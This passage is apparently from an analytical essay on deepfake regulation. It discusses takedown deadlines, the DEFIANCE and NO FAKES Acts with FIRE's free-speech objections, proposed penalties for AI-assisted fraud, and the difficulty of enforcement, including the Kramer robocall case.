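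The deadline helps victims because every extra day means more copies. But it also gives platforms a reason to delete pictures before investigating, so someone could get a lawful picture removed just because they dislike it. Aikey (2026) worries that removal isn't enough. State laws are inconsistent, and many victims have no meaningful remedy. Aikey discusses the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue, which Congress had not yet passed in March 2026.

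Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, would cover far more than sexual imagery. Members of both parties have reintroduced it in Congress. *Dean, Salazar Reintroduce Bill to Protect Americans from AI Deepfakes*, from the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, says the bill would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their own voice and likeness without censoring free speech. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, disputes the claim about free speech. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, but news is exempt only if the replica is the subject of the story or materially relevant to it. FIRE argues that a lawyer would therefore have to review any story about political deepfakes.

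That is probably an exaggeration for a story plainly about one particular deepfake, which seems to fit the exception easily, but it is a fair worry for less obvious cases. A large newspaper has lawyers who read risky stories before publication. A person with a small newsletter doesn't, and may decide that showing readers the fake isn't worth the risk, even though seeing it is often the best way to learn to recognise it.

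Other proposals add penalties for conduct that is already illegal. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a bill that would double the maximum fine for defrauding a financial institution, from $1 million to $2 million, when the criminal knowingly uses AI. It would also add AI-mediated deception to the definitions of mail fraud, with up to 20 years in prison, and wire fraud, with up to 30, and make it a crime to impersonate federal officials with deepfakes. The clearer definitions could help prosecutors, but the larger fine seems unlikely to deter anyone who can steal $25 million in one video call and expects not to be caught.

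Enforcement is hardest across borders. CNTI notes that most countries have no policy specifically about deepfakes. An American court also has little power over a Russian propagandist. Even domestic enforcement has had mixed results. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden robocall, $6 million under its rules on falsified caller IDs, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.
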